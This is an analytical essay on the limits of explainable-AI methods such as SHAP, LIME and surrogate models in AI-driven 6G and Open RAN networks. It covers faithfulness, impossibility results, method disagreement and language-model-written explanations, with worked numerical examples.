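# The limits of explainable AI in AI-driven communication networks

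## What networks ask of explainable AI

Explainable AI (XAI) is a family of methods that aim to make the outputs of machine-learning models understandable to people. Communication networks use such models to forecast traffic, allocate radio capacity, route data and flag attacks, and many researchers, equipment vendors and operators see explanation as the way to make the models trustworthy. Much of the research is about 6G, the mobile generation after 5G, in which the researchers expect software to make most operating decisions by itself.

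Engineers turned to machine learning for networks because hand-written rules were becoming inadequate. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting AI for Networking*, give the example of congestion control, the rules by which a sender slows down when a network fills up. Rules that work on cables need thorough reworking for radio links, where interference and broken connections also disrupt traffic. A model can learn the new conditions from data, but the deep neural networks that researchers commonly choose for routing, traffic prediction and anomaly detection can have millions or billions of parameters, too many for an engineer to trace how the model reached a decision.

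### Forecasting, control and intrusion detection

A forecasting model predicts how much traffic will arrive so that the operator can prepare capacity. In *Toward Native Explainable and Robust AI in 6G Networks*, Fiandrino, Attanasio and colleagues (2022) built one from 11 weeks of real measurements, taken in autumn 2019 from a 4G network in a large European metropolitan region. Their model is an LSTM, a neural network that retains information from earlier values as it processes a series. Its basic version takes the last hour of load, as 20 readings three minutes apart, and predicts the next reading. On the two weeks they held back for testing, its average error was 15% lower than that of a naive forecast that repeats the latest reading.

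Control models act on the network. Guo (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for 6G*, describes a controller that receives the interference, load and signal strength around a user and either keeps serving that user or moves the traffic to Wi-Fi. The controller is a deep reinforcement learning (DRL) agent, trained by trial and error to maximize a reward, in this case for using spectrum or energy efficiently. Lu, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* that DRL suits networks because each action changes the conditions for later ones and nobody has to label the best action in advance. Operators cannot let an untrained agent experiment on customers, so researchers mostly train these agents in simulators.

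In intrusion detection, a model at the edge of the network examines traffic flows and flags or clears each one, with little human oversight. *Trustworthy, Explainable, and Sustainable Decentralized Intelligence for 6G Networks* (2026) gives two reasons for explaining these decisions: to catch the model's errors early and to maintain trust in automated security. It also proposes that other programs could use the explanations as evidence and trigger a response to an attack without human input, a use that accounts of XAI usually leave out.

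### Open RAN and its control loops

In older mobile networks, the base station ran on its vendor's software. The operator could set performance targets but had little control over how the station met them. In 2018, five operators, including AT&T, China Mobile and Deutsche Telekom, founded the O-RAN Alliance to open up the radio access network (RAN), the part of a mobile network that connects devices by radio. *Intelligence as a Founding Principle* (Chih-Lin I, Xu and colleagues, 2026) traces how the alliance's specifications put a RAN intelligent controller (RIC) alongside the base stations. The RIC is a platform on which operators can install control applications from independent suppliers. It has two levels, and their applications work at different speeds.

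| Control loop | Where the decision is made | Typical decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 s (non-real-time) | rApps on the non-real-time RIC | Policies, model training, long-term planning of slices (shares of the network reserved for one type of service) |
| 10 ms to 1 s (near-real-time) | xApps on the near-real-time RIC | Handover of users between cells, load balancing, capacity per slice |
| Below 10 ms (real-time) | Software inside the base station | Scheduling of transmissions, beamforming |

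The fastest control loop remains closed to third parties. *Understanding O-RAN* (2022), a standard tutorial, lists this loop as a matter for further study, and *dApps* (2025) proposes opening it through small applications, called dApps, inside the base station. According to Lu and colleagues, the specifications still do not include dApps as a regular tier.

An energy-saving example from Chih-Lin I and colleagues shows how the levels work together. A base station with a large antenna array can save power by using less of it. An rApp determines how far the array can shrink while service still meets the operator's requirements, and passes those limits down as a policy. Within them, an xApp selects a configuration from current radio measurements and requests the change. Energy and quality measurements then go back for the next model update. An engineer who wants to know why a customer's connection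 slowed may therefore need an explanation that covers both applications, which may come from different suppliers.

These timescales limit what a human reader can do with an explanation. If an engineer needs half a minute to read one, an xApp's loop runs between 30 and 3,000 times before they finish. *Landing AI on Networks* (2022), written from an equipment vendor's viewpoint, accepts this limit and assigns the fast loop to automation, while people deal with the system in a slow loop, where explanation belongs.

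### How far operators have got in 2026

Vendors sell automation by arguing that people can no longer keep up. In March, ETN's *Nokia ja Ericsson tiivistävät yhteistyötä autonomisissa verkoissa* quoted Jenny Lindqvist of Ericsson as saying that in a stadium with 75,000 spectators, about 8,000 network parameters need adjusting some 1,200 times a minute, which would take perhaps a hundred people.

In the largest recent announcement, Verizon plans to roll out Ericsson's controller across the United States this year, according to the companies' early November release, published by Investing News Network as *Verizon and Ericsson partner to transform AI-native Autonomous Networks*. An rApp that reshapes cell coverage has already run in the field, and the companies report gains of up to 8.9% in downlink throughput. Verizon will also test and deploy three more rApps, called Cell Anomaly Detector,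 Root Cause Explainer and Anomaly General Optimizer.

Ericsson describes the detector as a deep-learning application that finds and groups patterns of trouble in cells. According to Ericsson, the Explainer then examines each cell with a detected issue, along with its neighbours, identifies the most likely root cause and recommends a remedy. This is an explanation of the network, although the Explainer's name could suggest that it explains the deep-learning model. An engineer could know the likely cause of a cell's trouble without knowing why the model flagged that cell. Here too, the explanation's users include a program, the Optimizer, which Ericsson says adjusts cell parameters every week in small automatic steps.

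In Germany, O2 Telefónica (2026) introduced a generative AI assistant called NOA in March. It analyses network data and recommends steps to engineers, who can question it in ordinary language. The company also uses a model to forecast demand at individual mobile sites. By 2030, it aims to reach Level 4 on the 0-to-5 scale of the TM Forum, an industry association. At that level, the system monitors, analyses and repairs by itself in normal operation, and people step in for complex or novel cases. RCR Wireless reports that the company's parent group counted 12 Level 4 use cases at the end of 2025.

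Deutsche Telekom has gone further in letting software act. Geelen writes in *Deutsche Telekom and Google Cloud Collaborate for Superior Network Experience* that the company's RAN Guardian agent went live in November 2025 and triggered over 100 remedial actions by itself around Christmas markets in its first month. The company promises "autonomous, explainable remediation" from the agent's successor, MINDR, and planned the first production releases for later in 2026. Vendors are also adding machine learning to their own software for the fastest control loop. TelecomTV's *The week in AI-native telco (31 Oct-6 Nov 2026)* (2026) lists a planned trial in Bahrain of an Ericsson scheduler that adapts each radio link, and a pre-commercial system in Ethiopia that steers beams.

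Nearly all of this comes from companies describing their own products. TelecomTV's *Vivo Brazil puts Ericsson's Agentic rApp as a Service to the test* quotes James Crawshaw of the research firm Omdia as saying that many suppliers claim to offer rApps but only a small number have demonstrated successful deployments in production. He was praising Ericsson, but his remark is also a reason to be cautious about other suppliers' claims.

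### The main kinds of explanation

Most explanations in the networking literature are post-hoc: a separate method produces them after training, for a model that stays as it is. The commonest form is feature attribution, which gives each input a score for its share in an output. SHAP, probably the best-known method of this kind, rests on a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a game among players who cooperate. The inputs take the place of the players, and the score of input *i* is

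$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

*N* is the set of all inputs and *n* their number. *S* stands for any group of inputs that leaves out *i*, and |*S*| for the number of inputs in the group; the sum runs over every such group, including the empty one. The value *v*(*S*) is the output to expect from the model when only the inputs in *S* are known and typical data stand in for the others. The square bracket is therefore what input *i* adds to the group. The fraction is a weight. If one reveals the inputs one at a time in random order, it gives the probability that exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. (The exclamation mark denotes a factorial: 3! is 3 × 2 × 1.)

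Suppose a forecaster has two inputs, the current load and the hour of the day. Its expected output is 60 MB per minute with neither known, 70 with only the load, 64 with only the hour, and 72 with both. The load adds 10 if it comes first and 8 if it comes second, so its score is the average, 9. The hour adds 4 or 2, so its score is 3. The scores always add up to the difference between the expected output with no inputs known and the output with all of them known, which here is 12. The number of input combinations doubles with every further input, so practical software usually approximates the scores.

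Fiandrino and colleagues applied SHAP to their traffic forecaster, along with a second method that passes relevance backwards through the network's weights. The two methods gave similar results, with the newest and oldest readings in the hour mattering more than the middle ones. But the researchers argue that highlighting an input does not explain how it matters given the nature of the data, and that a proper tool should also uncover which patterns cause the errors.

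LIME, the other widely used method, approximates the model's behaviour around a single case, such as a flow that the model flagged. It generates many slightly altered copies of the case and runs the model on all of them. It then fits a simple model to the results, typically a linear one with one coefficient per input, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The fit balances a small error near the original case against a small number of terms. The coefficients are the explanation, and they hold only near the original case.

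A surrogate is a simple model trained to reproduce the outputs of a complex one, either across a wide range of cases or for the whole model. An analyst then reads the simple model in place of the complex one. Zhang and colleagues describe how Meng and colleagues trained decision trees to stand in for deep-learning systems in networks. Analysts judge a surrogate by its fidelity, the share of cases in which it gives the same output as the original.

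A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input, usually the smallest possible, that would have changed the model's output. For example, a detector would have cleared a flow if it had sent half as many packets. People can act on such an explanation, but it does not show how the model weighs its inputs in general.

An interpretable model needs none of these additions, because a person can follow its computation. Such models run in commercial networks. AT&T, for example, configures base stations with Auric, which Fiandrino and colleagues cite for its use of decision trees. But small trees and linear formulas have problems, including overfitting and difficulty capturing non-linear patterns. Zhang and colleagues add that even a transparent model may need explaining to someone without technical training.

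### Trust, fault-finding, safety and accountability

Writers on networks often mention several purposes of explanation together. These purposes are worth separating because an explanation can serve one and fail another.

Trust is the most commonly stated goal of explainable AI in networks. Rezaei, Ayoub and colleagues (2026) report in *Bridging the Trust Gap in AI-Driven Optical Networks with Structured Explainability* that operators distrust the opaque outputs of models in optical networks, and they find existing explanation methods helpful but insufficient. Trust also appeals to vendors, and Ericsson's *Explainable AI* says that XAI "helps attaining human trust". But more trust is an improvement only if the system deserves it, and an explanation that leads engineers to accept everything makes the network worse. Operators need calibrated trust, which means relying on the system when it is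 right and overruling it when it is wrong.

Engineers and data scientists want explanations that help them find faults. Guo lists what the operators of a deep-learning system cannot tell: which data features drive its decisions, where they need more or better data, how to improve the design once more data stops helping, and what hidden bias exists in the data or algorithm. Zhang and colleagues expect explanations to expose wrong labels, badly chosen features and models that have drifted out of date. Explanations for these purposes must accurately reflect the model, but they do not need to arrive within milliseconds.

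Safety means that the network avoids harmful behaviour, including in new conditions. In *Bootstrapping Trust in ML4Nets Solutions with Hybrid Explainability*, Elfandi, Sagalyn and colleagues distinguish safety from trust, writing that black-box models have hindered both operators' trust and effective safety guarantees. Unlike a local explanation, which concerns one case that has already occurred, a guarantee covers cases nobody has examined yet.

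Accountability means answering for a decision afterwards to a customer, a business partner or a court. *Landing AI on Networks* says that an approximate, post-hoc account may be enough for business purposes, but that forensic proof of legal compliance may require faithfulness, meaning that the explanation correctly reflects the process behind the output. This requirement pushes designers towards building explainability into the model itself. Accountability becomes more pressing as software acts on its own. TelecomTV asked in November how much autonomy an operator can safely give an agent without proof of what it did, why, and whether it stayed within its bounds. A log may show what the agent did and whether it stayed within its bounds, but showing why it acted requires an explanation.

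### The proponents' case

6G is meant to carry services such as autonomous driving and remote surgery, but its designers are replacing mathematical models that engineers understand with deep learning that they do not. This reduces trust just as more comes to depend on the network. Guo argues that people can at least attempt to explain themselves when asked, and that machines need an equal capability if there is to be trust and a concrete path to greater safety and reliability. He says a good explanation requires that the prediction is correct and that it rests on the right features and logic, "agreeable to human reasoning/experience". However, an explanation can agree with an expert's reasoning, as the second condition requires, without matching the model's computation.

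Guo also appeals to law, citing the European Union's data protection regulation, American rules on credit scores and a French act on public algorithms. This part of the case is weak. The European passage he cites is a recital, which guides the interpretation of a regulation but is not itself binding. All three texts also concern decisions about people, so applying them to the allocation of radio capacity requires a further argument.

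Wang, Qureshi and colleagues (2021) argue in *Applications of Explainable AI for 6G* that a faster network makes more automatic decisions in any given period, and so more wrong ones, at a speed designers and users cannot comprehend. They say XAI can reduce the risk of losing control. It would help service providers trace the root cause of incorrect decisions, let legal auditors check whether private attributes such as race or gender drove an outcome, and give end-users a plain reason for a recommendation. They also say that many decisions need no explanation, and they warn of heavy losses where XAI fails to work as expected.

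Fiandrino and colleagues have a broader programme, in which engineers would trust the way AI operates and understand its logic. They propose a dedicated function in the 6G core network that would hold ready-made tools for explaining models and for testing them against manipulated inputs. Explanation and testing support each other in this design, because understanding a model helps engineers strengthen it and disturbing its inputs reveals where it is weak. They add that AI would need formal verification, a mathematical proof that it meets a specification, as well as explanation before anyone could call it fully trustworthy. They concede that existing verification tools handle only simple neural networks.

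*Generative Explainability for Next-Generation Networks* (2026), which uses the quality of optical connections as its case, says XAI is essential both before deployment, to check whether a model behaves validly, and wherever a person may have to validate or override a decision. It concludes that explanations people can read support trust and ultimately lead to safer and more efficient operation.

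By 2022, some researchers in the field had already objected that explainability alone does not earn the trust of network operations teams, whose members have decades of collective experience with critical infrastructure. They argued that models need other properties too, including accountability, before they are widely deployed, and that these experts should help train and validate the explainable models. On this view, explanations are still useful, for instance in cleaning data and making labels consistent, but they cannot replace the working relationship through which a team comes to rely on a tool.

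### The argument in five premises

None of these works sets out the full route from "explainable" to "fit to deploy", and several of their authors would stop short of its end. Anyone who does want to deploy a model on the strength of its explanations needs something like the following premises:

1. The explanation reports what the model computes.
2. What it reports reveals the model's faults and how to remedy them.
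3. It comes in time and at an acceptable cost in computing and accuracy.
4. Its readers rely on the model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong.
5. A system so explained and supervised stays safe in conditions not yet seen.

Therefore the operator may deploy the system on the strength of its explanations.

The conclusion depends on all five, but most uses of explanation require fewer. A data scientist who spends a week debugging a traffic forecaster needs a faithful explanation that exposes faults, but can wait hours for it. A court also needs a faithful explanation, and speed hardly matters. When an application blocks traffic as soon as an attribution score crosses a threshold, nobody reads the score and can overrule the decision, so an unfaithful score directly affects the network.

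## Whether an explanation reports what the model computes

Under Premise 1, an explanation must be faithful, meaning that it must report what the model computes. Faithfulness is hard to check directly, because an engineer who already knew what the model computes would not need the explanation. Researchers therefore rely on indirect tests, but some common ones measure a different property.

### Faithfulness and the properties mistaken for it

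Researchers usually test whether an explanation is faithful by masking the inputs it ranks highest, or adding noise to them, and checking whether the model's output or performance gets worse. If little changes, the model barely uses those inputs. *Explainable AI for Next-Generation Wireless Physical Layer* (Xiao, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of XAI for radio links, describes this test. Arreche and Abdallah (2025) use a similar one for intrusion detectors in *A Comparative Analysis of DNN-based White-Box Explainable AI Methods in Network Security*. They train and test the detector without the top-ranked features, and count a large loss of accuracy in the explanation's favour.

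Plausibility, a separate property, is whether an explanation makes sense to experts in the field, and it is measured by asking them. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that assigned scanning protocols in neuroradiology, and an attribution method that marked the words important to the model. Removing those words sharply reduced the model's performance, so the explanation passed the masking test. But expert reviewers found that the marked words often missed the clinically decisive points and included many generic terms. Afroogh and colleagues point out that nobody could tell whether the explanation accurately reported a bad model that relied on generic terms, or was wrong in a way the masking test was too weak to detect.

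Stability means that the explanation stays the same when it should. Arreche and Abdallah measure it by explaining the same sample several times and counting how many of the top features recur. Xiao and colleagues also mention comparing the rankings for similar inputs. But a method that returned one fixed ranking for every model would be perfectly stable, and the ranking would not reflect what any of the models computes. According to Afroogh and colleagues, Adebayo's group scrambled the parameters of trained models and found that one gradient-based method, Guided BackProp, still produced much the same explanations. Instability is not always a defect, because if a radio channel changes and the model starts to weigh its inputs differently, a faithful explanation has to change too.

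Surrogate models are usually evaluated by fidelity, which measures how closely their outputs match those of the original model. A surrogate with high fidelity may still reach those outputs in a different way, and the difference can be large with network data because so many of the measurements are correlated.

### Two sets of Shapley values for one model

Suppose a model receives two KPIs from a cell, the throughput $x_1$ and the load $x_2$, both in Mbit/s. It outputs $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$. The two KPIs always have the same value. Their mean is 40 and their current value is 100, so the Shapley scores must sum to the difference, 60.

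The Shapley formula uses the expected output *v*(*S*) for every group *S* of known inputs, which can be calculated in two ways. Intervening means setting the known inputs to their present values and drawing the others from the data independently of the known ones. Conditioning means averaging the output over only those past cases in which the known inputs had their present values.

| Known inputs | *v*(*S*) by intervening | *v*(*S*) by conditioning |
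|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 40 |
| Throughput only | 100 | 100 |
| Load only | 40 | 100 |
| Both | 100 | 100 |

The two columns differ in a single row. Setting the load to 100 while the throughput varies as usual leaves the average output at 40, because the model never looks at the load. But in every past case with a load of 100, the throughput was also 100, and so was the output. With each score averaged over the two orders of the inputs, intervening gives

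$$\phi_1=\tfrac12[(100-40)+(100-40)]=60,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12[(40-40)+(100-100)]=0$$

and conditioning gives

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12[(100-40)+(100-100)]=30,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12[(100-40)+(100-100)]=30.$$

Both results are correct applications of the formula. The scores of 60 and 0 measure how the output would respond to a change in the model's inputs. The scores of 30 and 30 measure how much each KPI reveals about the output, whether or not the model uses it. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two versions agree only when the inputs are independent, but KPIs from one cell are rarely independent.

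Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between intervening and conditioning depends on the purpose, and they tested both on two tasks. For the first, they trained a model to predict default on peer-to-peer loans, then set each applicant's top-ranked features to their average values, one after another. The predicted risk fell much further when the ranking came from intervening. The second task was to find the 40 genes, out of 1,000, that the researchers had chosen to determine a simulated drug response. Conditioning found more of them, because it spreads credit over related genes instead of giving it all to the one the model happens to use. Premise 1 is about the model, so intervening suits it. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) goes further and calls the conditional scores misleading, using an example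 similar to the one above.

To compute the scores by intervening, however, the software had to run the model on a throughput of 40 with a load of 100, a combination that never occurs in this cell. That did no harm here because the model ignores the load, but a deep network that uses both inputs could return almost anything for such a combination. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) describes this as forcing the model to extrapolate into regions with little or no training data. The score then partly reflects how the model behaves in situations that never occur in the communication network. Conditioning avoids these combinations, but, as *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out, it requires another model of how the inputs depend on one another, and that model can also be wrong.

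If a paper reports "SHAP values" without naming the version, readers can't tell which quantity the values measure. Chen and colleagues add that the original SHAP work defined the scores by conditioning but approximated them by intervening. The choice has more direct consequences when a program acts on the scores. For the same model and traffic, a program that raises an alarm whenever the load's score passes 20 would raise it under conditioning but not under intervening.

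The example also shows how two of the measures above can fail. A surrogate that outputs $x_2$ has a fidelity of 100%, although it uses the one input that the model ignores. An engineer would discover the error only when a faulty counter made the two KPIs diverge. And if someone removes the throughput and retrains the model, as the descriptive-accuracy test requires, the new model can use the load and lose no accuracy. The test would then count against an explanation that correctly named the throughput. Masking the throughput in the original model gives the correct result, because the output drops from 100 to 40.

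### What the impossibility results prove

Choosing to intervene does not settle whether an explanation reports what the model computes. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines whether attribution scores let a user infer how a model behaves near a given case, meaning whether the output rises, falls or stays the same when one input changes slightly and the others stay fixed. An operator needs to know this before moving traffic off a cell based on a model that predicts delay.

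The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. In a complete method, the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a baseline, such as the training data. In a linear method, if the model is a sum of separate functions of its inputs, each input's score depends only on that input's own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients accumulates the model's gradients (its rates of change) along a path from a baseline case to the case being explained.

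An input can score zero even when the prediction is sensitive to it. Suppose a model predicts delay from load alone, and both its prediction for the present load and its average prediction are 20 ms. Completeness then fixes the load's score at 20 − 20 = 0, even though the predicted delay may be climbing steeply at that load. The score measures the difference between the present prediction and the average. An operator who wants to know how steeply delay changes with load could therefore misread the zero as meaning that load does not matter.

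Bilodeau and colleagues turn this into a general result. A user looks at the scores and has to decide between two candidate behaviours, for instance rising and falling. Specificity is the probability of recognising the first behaviour, taken for the least favourable model that has it, and sensitivity is the same for the second. For every complete and linear method and every rule for reading its scores,

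$$\text{specificity}+\text{sensitivity}\le 1.$$

A user who ignores the scores and tosses a coin gets 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The proof shows that for any behaviour near the case and any score, some model has both. The construction gives the model the chosen behaviour near the case, then adjusts the model far away, where the baseline lies, until it produces the chosen score.

The theorem makes two assumptions. First, the input must be able to vary around the case being explained, and the baseline must include some data outside that range. Second, the family of possible models must be rich enough to combine any local behaviour with straight-line pieces elsewhere, which neural networks of reasonable size can do. The theorem does not cover linear models, which most attribution methods explain correctly.

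The result is about the worst case, and the models that operators actually train may not be ones on which SHAP fails. Bilodeau and colleagues address this objection with a proof and experiments. For a very simple family of one-input models with a randomly drawn coefficient, they prove that the sign of the score disagrees with the direction of the slope at least a quarter of the time. They also trained neural networks on eight standard datasets of tables and images, none from communication networks. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing, both at telling whether an input should go up or down and at telling whether the model was sensitive to it. Plain gradients and LIME could do better on simple tables, but no method did better on images.

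These results also count against a claim by Arreche and Abdallah about intrusion detection. They consider methods that use the model's own parameters, such as Integrated Gradients, more reliable than SHAP and LIME, because these methods work on the model itself rather than an approximation. On their account, a wrong explanation from such a method would point to a fault in the model. But Guided BackProp also has access to the parameters, and its explanations barely changed when the parameters were scrambled.

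*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves an impossibility result for very simple functions with only one group of correlated inputs. It also proves a positive result for methods that score whole groups of inputs. In the KPI example, throughput and load scored as one group receive 60 whether one intervenes or conditions. The engineer learns that the pair matters, but not which of the two the model uses.

### High scores for inputs that seem not to matter

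In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) raise a different objection to Shapley values that applies even when the values are exact. They define relevance logically. A set of inputs is sufficient if fixing them at their current values guarantees the current output, whatever values the other inputs take. An input is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would become insufficient if any of its inputs were removed.

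Their example has four inputs, each 0 or 1, and can be read as an alarm that sounds if a maintenance flag is off and exactly one of three fault flags is on. All four flags are currently off, so the alarm is silent. With the three fault flags off, it stays silent whether the maintenance flag is on or off, so the maintenance flag is irrelevant to the present silence. Yet its Shapley value is 0.17, the largest in absolute size, while each fault flag gets −0.12.

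This happens because Shapley values average over combinations of the flags. The alarm sounds in 3 of the 16 combinations, and all 3 are among the 8 with the maintenance flag off. Learning that the flag is off therefore doubles the chance of an alarm, and the flag receives credit for this even though it makes no difference to the case being explained.

Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no inputs. In 61.72% of the functions, an irrelevant input outranked a relevant one in at least one case. This misranking occurred in 105,184 of the 1,048,544 individual cases, or about 10%. In 1.90% of the functions, an irrelevant input ranked highest. Their earlier paper *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) had shown that a relevant input can score exactly zero, and *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) extended the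 proof of misranking to functions with any number of yes-or-no inputs.

They conclude that Shapley values are fundamentally flawed as explanations, which seems too strong. The calculation treats every combination of inputs as equally likely, which is never true of network data, and the verdict of "irrelevant" depends on the logical definition. Shapley values are unsuitable for finding what guaranteed the present output, but an engineer can use them to find what moved the output away from its average, and the maintenance flag did contribute to that.

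Another problem comes from suppressor variables, which *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) defines as inputs that are statistically independent of the prediction target but improve the prediction when combined with other inputs. For example, one sensor might record a wanted signal plus interference, while a second records only the interference. A model can recover the signal perfectly by subtracting the second reading from the first. The second reading alone carries no information about the signal, but the model needs it to remove the interference.

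In that paper's simulations, various explanation methods failed to reject such inputs as unimportant. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) analyzes a two-input problem mathematically and shows that most of the methods it studied credit the suppressor when the noise in the inputs is correlated. This correctly describes the model, but it misleads an engineer who takes a high score to mean that the second sensor carries information about the signal, or who looks there for the cause of a change in the signal. According to the 2021 paper, the damage suppressors do in practice is hard to estimate and probably differs between fields. It recommends simulations that use realistic data from each field and have a known right answer.

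### How far methods disagree on network data

If attribution methods all reported what the model computes, they should rank features similarly. Sarpong and Commey cite the best-known comparison, Krishna and colleagues' *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), which covered six methods and four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Agreement depends a good deal on the type of data and what counts as a feature. On images, LIME and a version of SHAP had a correlation of 0.90 when both scored patches of the picture. Integrated Gradients and a related method, which scored single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

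In network security, many studies use SHAP and LIME to explain models trained on CICIDS-2017, a public benchmark of normal and attack traffic. *Extending XReason* (2025) criticizes this practice and tests both methods. Run twice on the same cases, SHAP produced identical scores and rankings every time. LIME, which builds each explanation from randomly altered copies of the case, never did. The paper then compared the rankings with formal explanations, which use logic to find a smallest set of inputs that guarantees the output. The average rank correlation was 0.14 for SHAP and 0.18 for LIME. Correlations for single cases ranged from −0.28 to 0.59 for SHAP and from −0.70 to 0.72 for LIME.

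SHAP was perfectly stable but had almost nothing in common with the formal explanations. The low correlations do not prove that SHAP is wrong about the model. The formal method sorts inputs into only two ranks, in the explanation or out of it, so even a very good detailed ranking could not reach a correlation of 1. Also, as the alarm example showed, the inputs that guarantee an output need not be the ones that moved it away from the average.

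Closer agreement appears in *Explainable Adaptive Zero Trust Framework for AWS with Adversarial Robustness Evaluation* (2026), a study of a system that flags suspicious sessions in a cloud service. LIME and SHAP agreed on the three most influential features in 91.4% of 500 high-risk cases, and most of the disagreements came from two features with nearly equal scores. However, LIME was explaining an Isolation Forest, a model that looks for outliers, and the paper states that its SHAP tool is incompatible with that type of model, so it is unclear whether the two sets of scores describe the same decisions. Even if they do, both methods could be mistaken.

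Analysts may also misread correct scores. *SoK* (2022), a review of explainable machine learning in computer security, found that LIME gave very low weights to every feature for almost all the network flows it explained. According to the review, these weights indicate low confidence in LIME's account of the model around that flow. An analyst would probably conclude instead that no feature mattered much and that similar flows should get the same label. Low SHAP scores do not indicate low confidence, so the analyst has to know how each tool works before comparing them. Sarpong and Commey add that people can also manipulate explanations.

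### Whether an explanation can be both faithful and understandable

Better methods might reduce some of these problems, but Afroogh and colleagues argue that the main one would remain. They object to using post-hoc explanations of complex models, such as deep networks, to earn users' trust. Their objection does not cover interpretable models, and they accept that explanation tools can help developers debug.

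According to one argument, no post-hoc explanation can be both faithful and understandable. An explanation that captures how a deep network actually works has to be about as intricate as the network, so most users cannot follow it. Simplifying the explanation enough for users to follow leaves out or smooths over details, which makes it incomplete or plainly false. Users then believe they understand a system that they do not.

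A second argument is that surrogate models are self-defeating. If a surrogate matches the original model completely and faithfully, the original was understandable after all and needed no surrogate. If it doesn't, nobody knows how the surrogate relates to the original, so another model is needed to explain that relation, then another to explain that one, and so on without end.

The second argument is the weaker of the two. An engineer can find where a surrogate departs from the original by running both on the same traffic and recording the differences. This takes data and time but no third model, so it does not start an endless series of models. The KPI example showed that fidelity has limits, which is a reason to test the surrogate on unusual inputs, such as those where load and throughput differ.

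The dilemma is more serious, but it conflates two properties that Afroogh and colleagues define separately in their own glossary. A faithful explanation accurately represents what the model computes, and a complete one gives sufficient detail. A short explanation of a large model must be incomplete, but it can still be true. In the KPI example, "This model ignores the load" is exactly true, and anyone can understand it. The same sentence about a real model could be true while leaving out nearly everything else one might want to know.

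Work that is otherwise critical of explanations supports this reply. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient correctly shows whether a model is sensitive to an input, provided the change is small enough. For larger changes, they recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model many times with altered inputs. For example, an analyst can check whether a detector would have cleared a flow at half the packet rate by halving that input and rerunning the detector. The answer is faithful because it comes from the model itself. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) finds that counterfactual methods rank features quite differently from LIME and SHAP. It suggests that the methods may capture different notions, such as what was necessary for an output and what was sufficient, and does not treat the difference as a flaw in any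 of them.

But a partial explanation can be true and still mislead a user. Afroogh and colleagues repeat an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which a method had to explain why a picture of a dog might be labeled "husky" and then why it might be labeled "flute". The two explanations were almost identical. Each may have correctly shown which part of the picture the model used, but neither showed why the model would choose one label over the other. The equivalent in a network would be an explanation that cites packet size both when the detector flags a flow and when it clears one.

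The reply therefore supports only a narrower version of premise 1, that an explanation can faithfully report one thing about a model if somebody has first specified that thing and picked a method that measures it. This is easy for the load in a single cell. But engineers could ask far more questions about a deep model with hundreds of correlated KPIs than anyone will write down in advance. A faithful answer to one of them, such as which inputs moved today's forecast away from the average, does not show what the model will do when the traffic changes tomorrow.

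## Explanations written by language models

Engineers can ask a language model, the type of system behind chatbots, almost anything about a decision and get a fluent explanation. This seems to spare them the work of specifying a question and finding a method that measures the answer. But the explanation reads just as well when it is wrong, so its value depends on what someone can check it against, which varies with where the text comes from.

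| Where the text comes from | What an engineer can check it against | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| A language model rewrites another model's attribution scores | The scores | Whether the scores reflect what the other model computes |
| A language model justifies its own recommendation | Network data, for claims about the network; the model's answers to altered inputs, for claims about its reasons | Influences that nobody thought to alter |
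| An agent (a language model that runs commands on equipment and reads the results) writes down its reasoning as it works | The same, plus a record of its commands and their results | Why it chose those commands and drew that conclusion |

### Turning another model's scores into prose

Before setting up a light path through an optical network, an operator has to predict whether the signal will arrive with few enough errors. In *Generative Explainability for Next-Generation Networks*, a conventional machine-learning model predicts the error rate from 12 features, such as the path's length and its number of spans (sections of fibre between amplifiers). The researchers picked 40 predictions at random, computed SHAP scores for each, and had the language model DeepSeek-R1 put the scores into words.

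The study compared a baseline prompt, which supplied only each feature's score, with a structured prompt that added interaction values. These values measure how much the joint effect of two features differs from the sum of their separate effects. The structured prompt also explained what positive and negative scores mean, and asked for the two or three strongest features and practical advice on lowering the error rate. Two senior researchers who had applied XAI to optical networks rated the texts independently, without knowing which prompt had produced each one.

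| Rating | Baseline prompt | Structured prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 96.3% | 97.5% |
| Highlights the most important points | 88.8% | 95.0% |
| Usefulness, from 0 to 5 | 3.77 | 4.38 |

Two judges rated 40 texts per prompt, so the difference in correctness is one judgement in 80. The gain in usefulness is larger, but the prompts differ in several ways, so the interaction values may not explain all of it. The usefulness ratings are also the impressions of two XAI specialists, and only experiments with working analysts can show whether such text improves their decisions.

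The study counted a text as correct if it agreed with the SHAP output, so the 97.5% measures how accurately the texts report the SHAP scores. It does not measure how faithful they are to the model that predicts the error rate. Where the scores are misleading, a text that reports them accurately is misleading too, and more people can understand the text than the scores.

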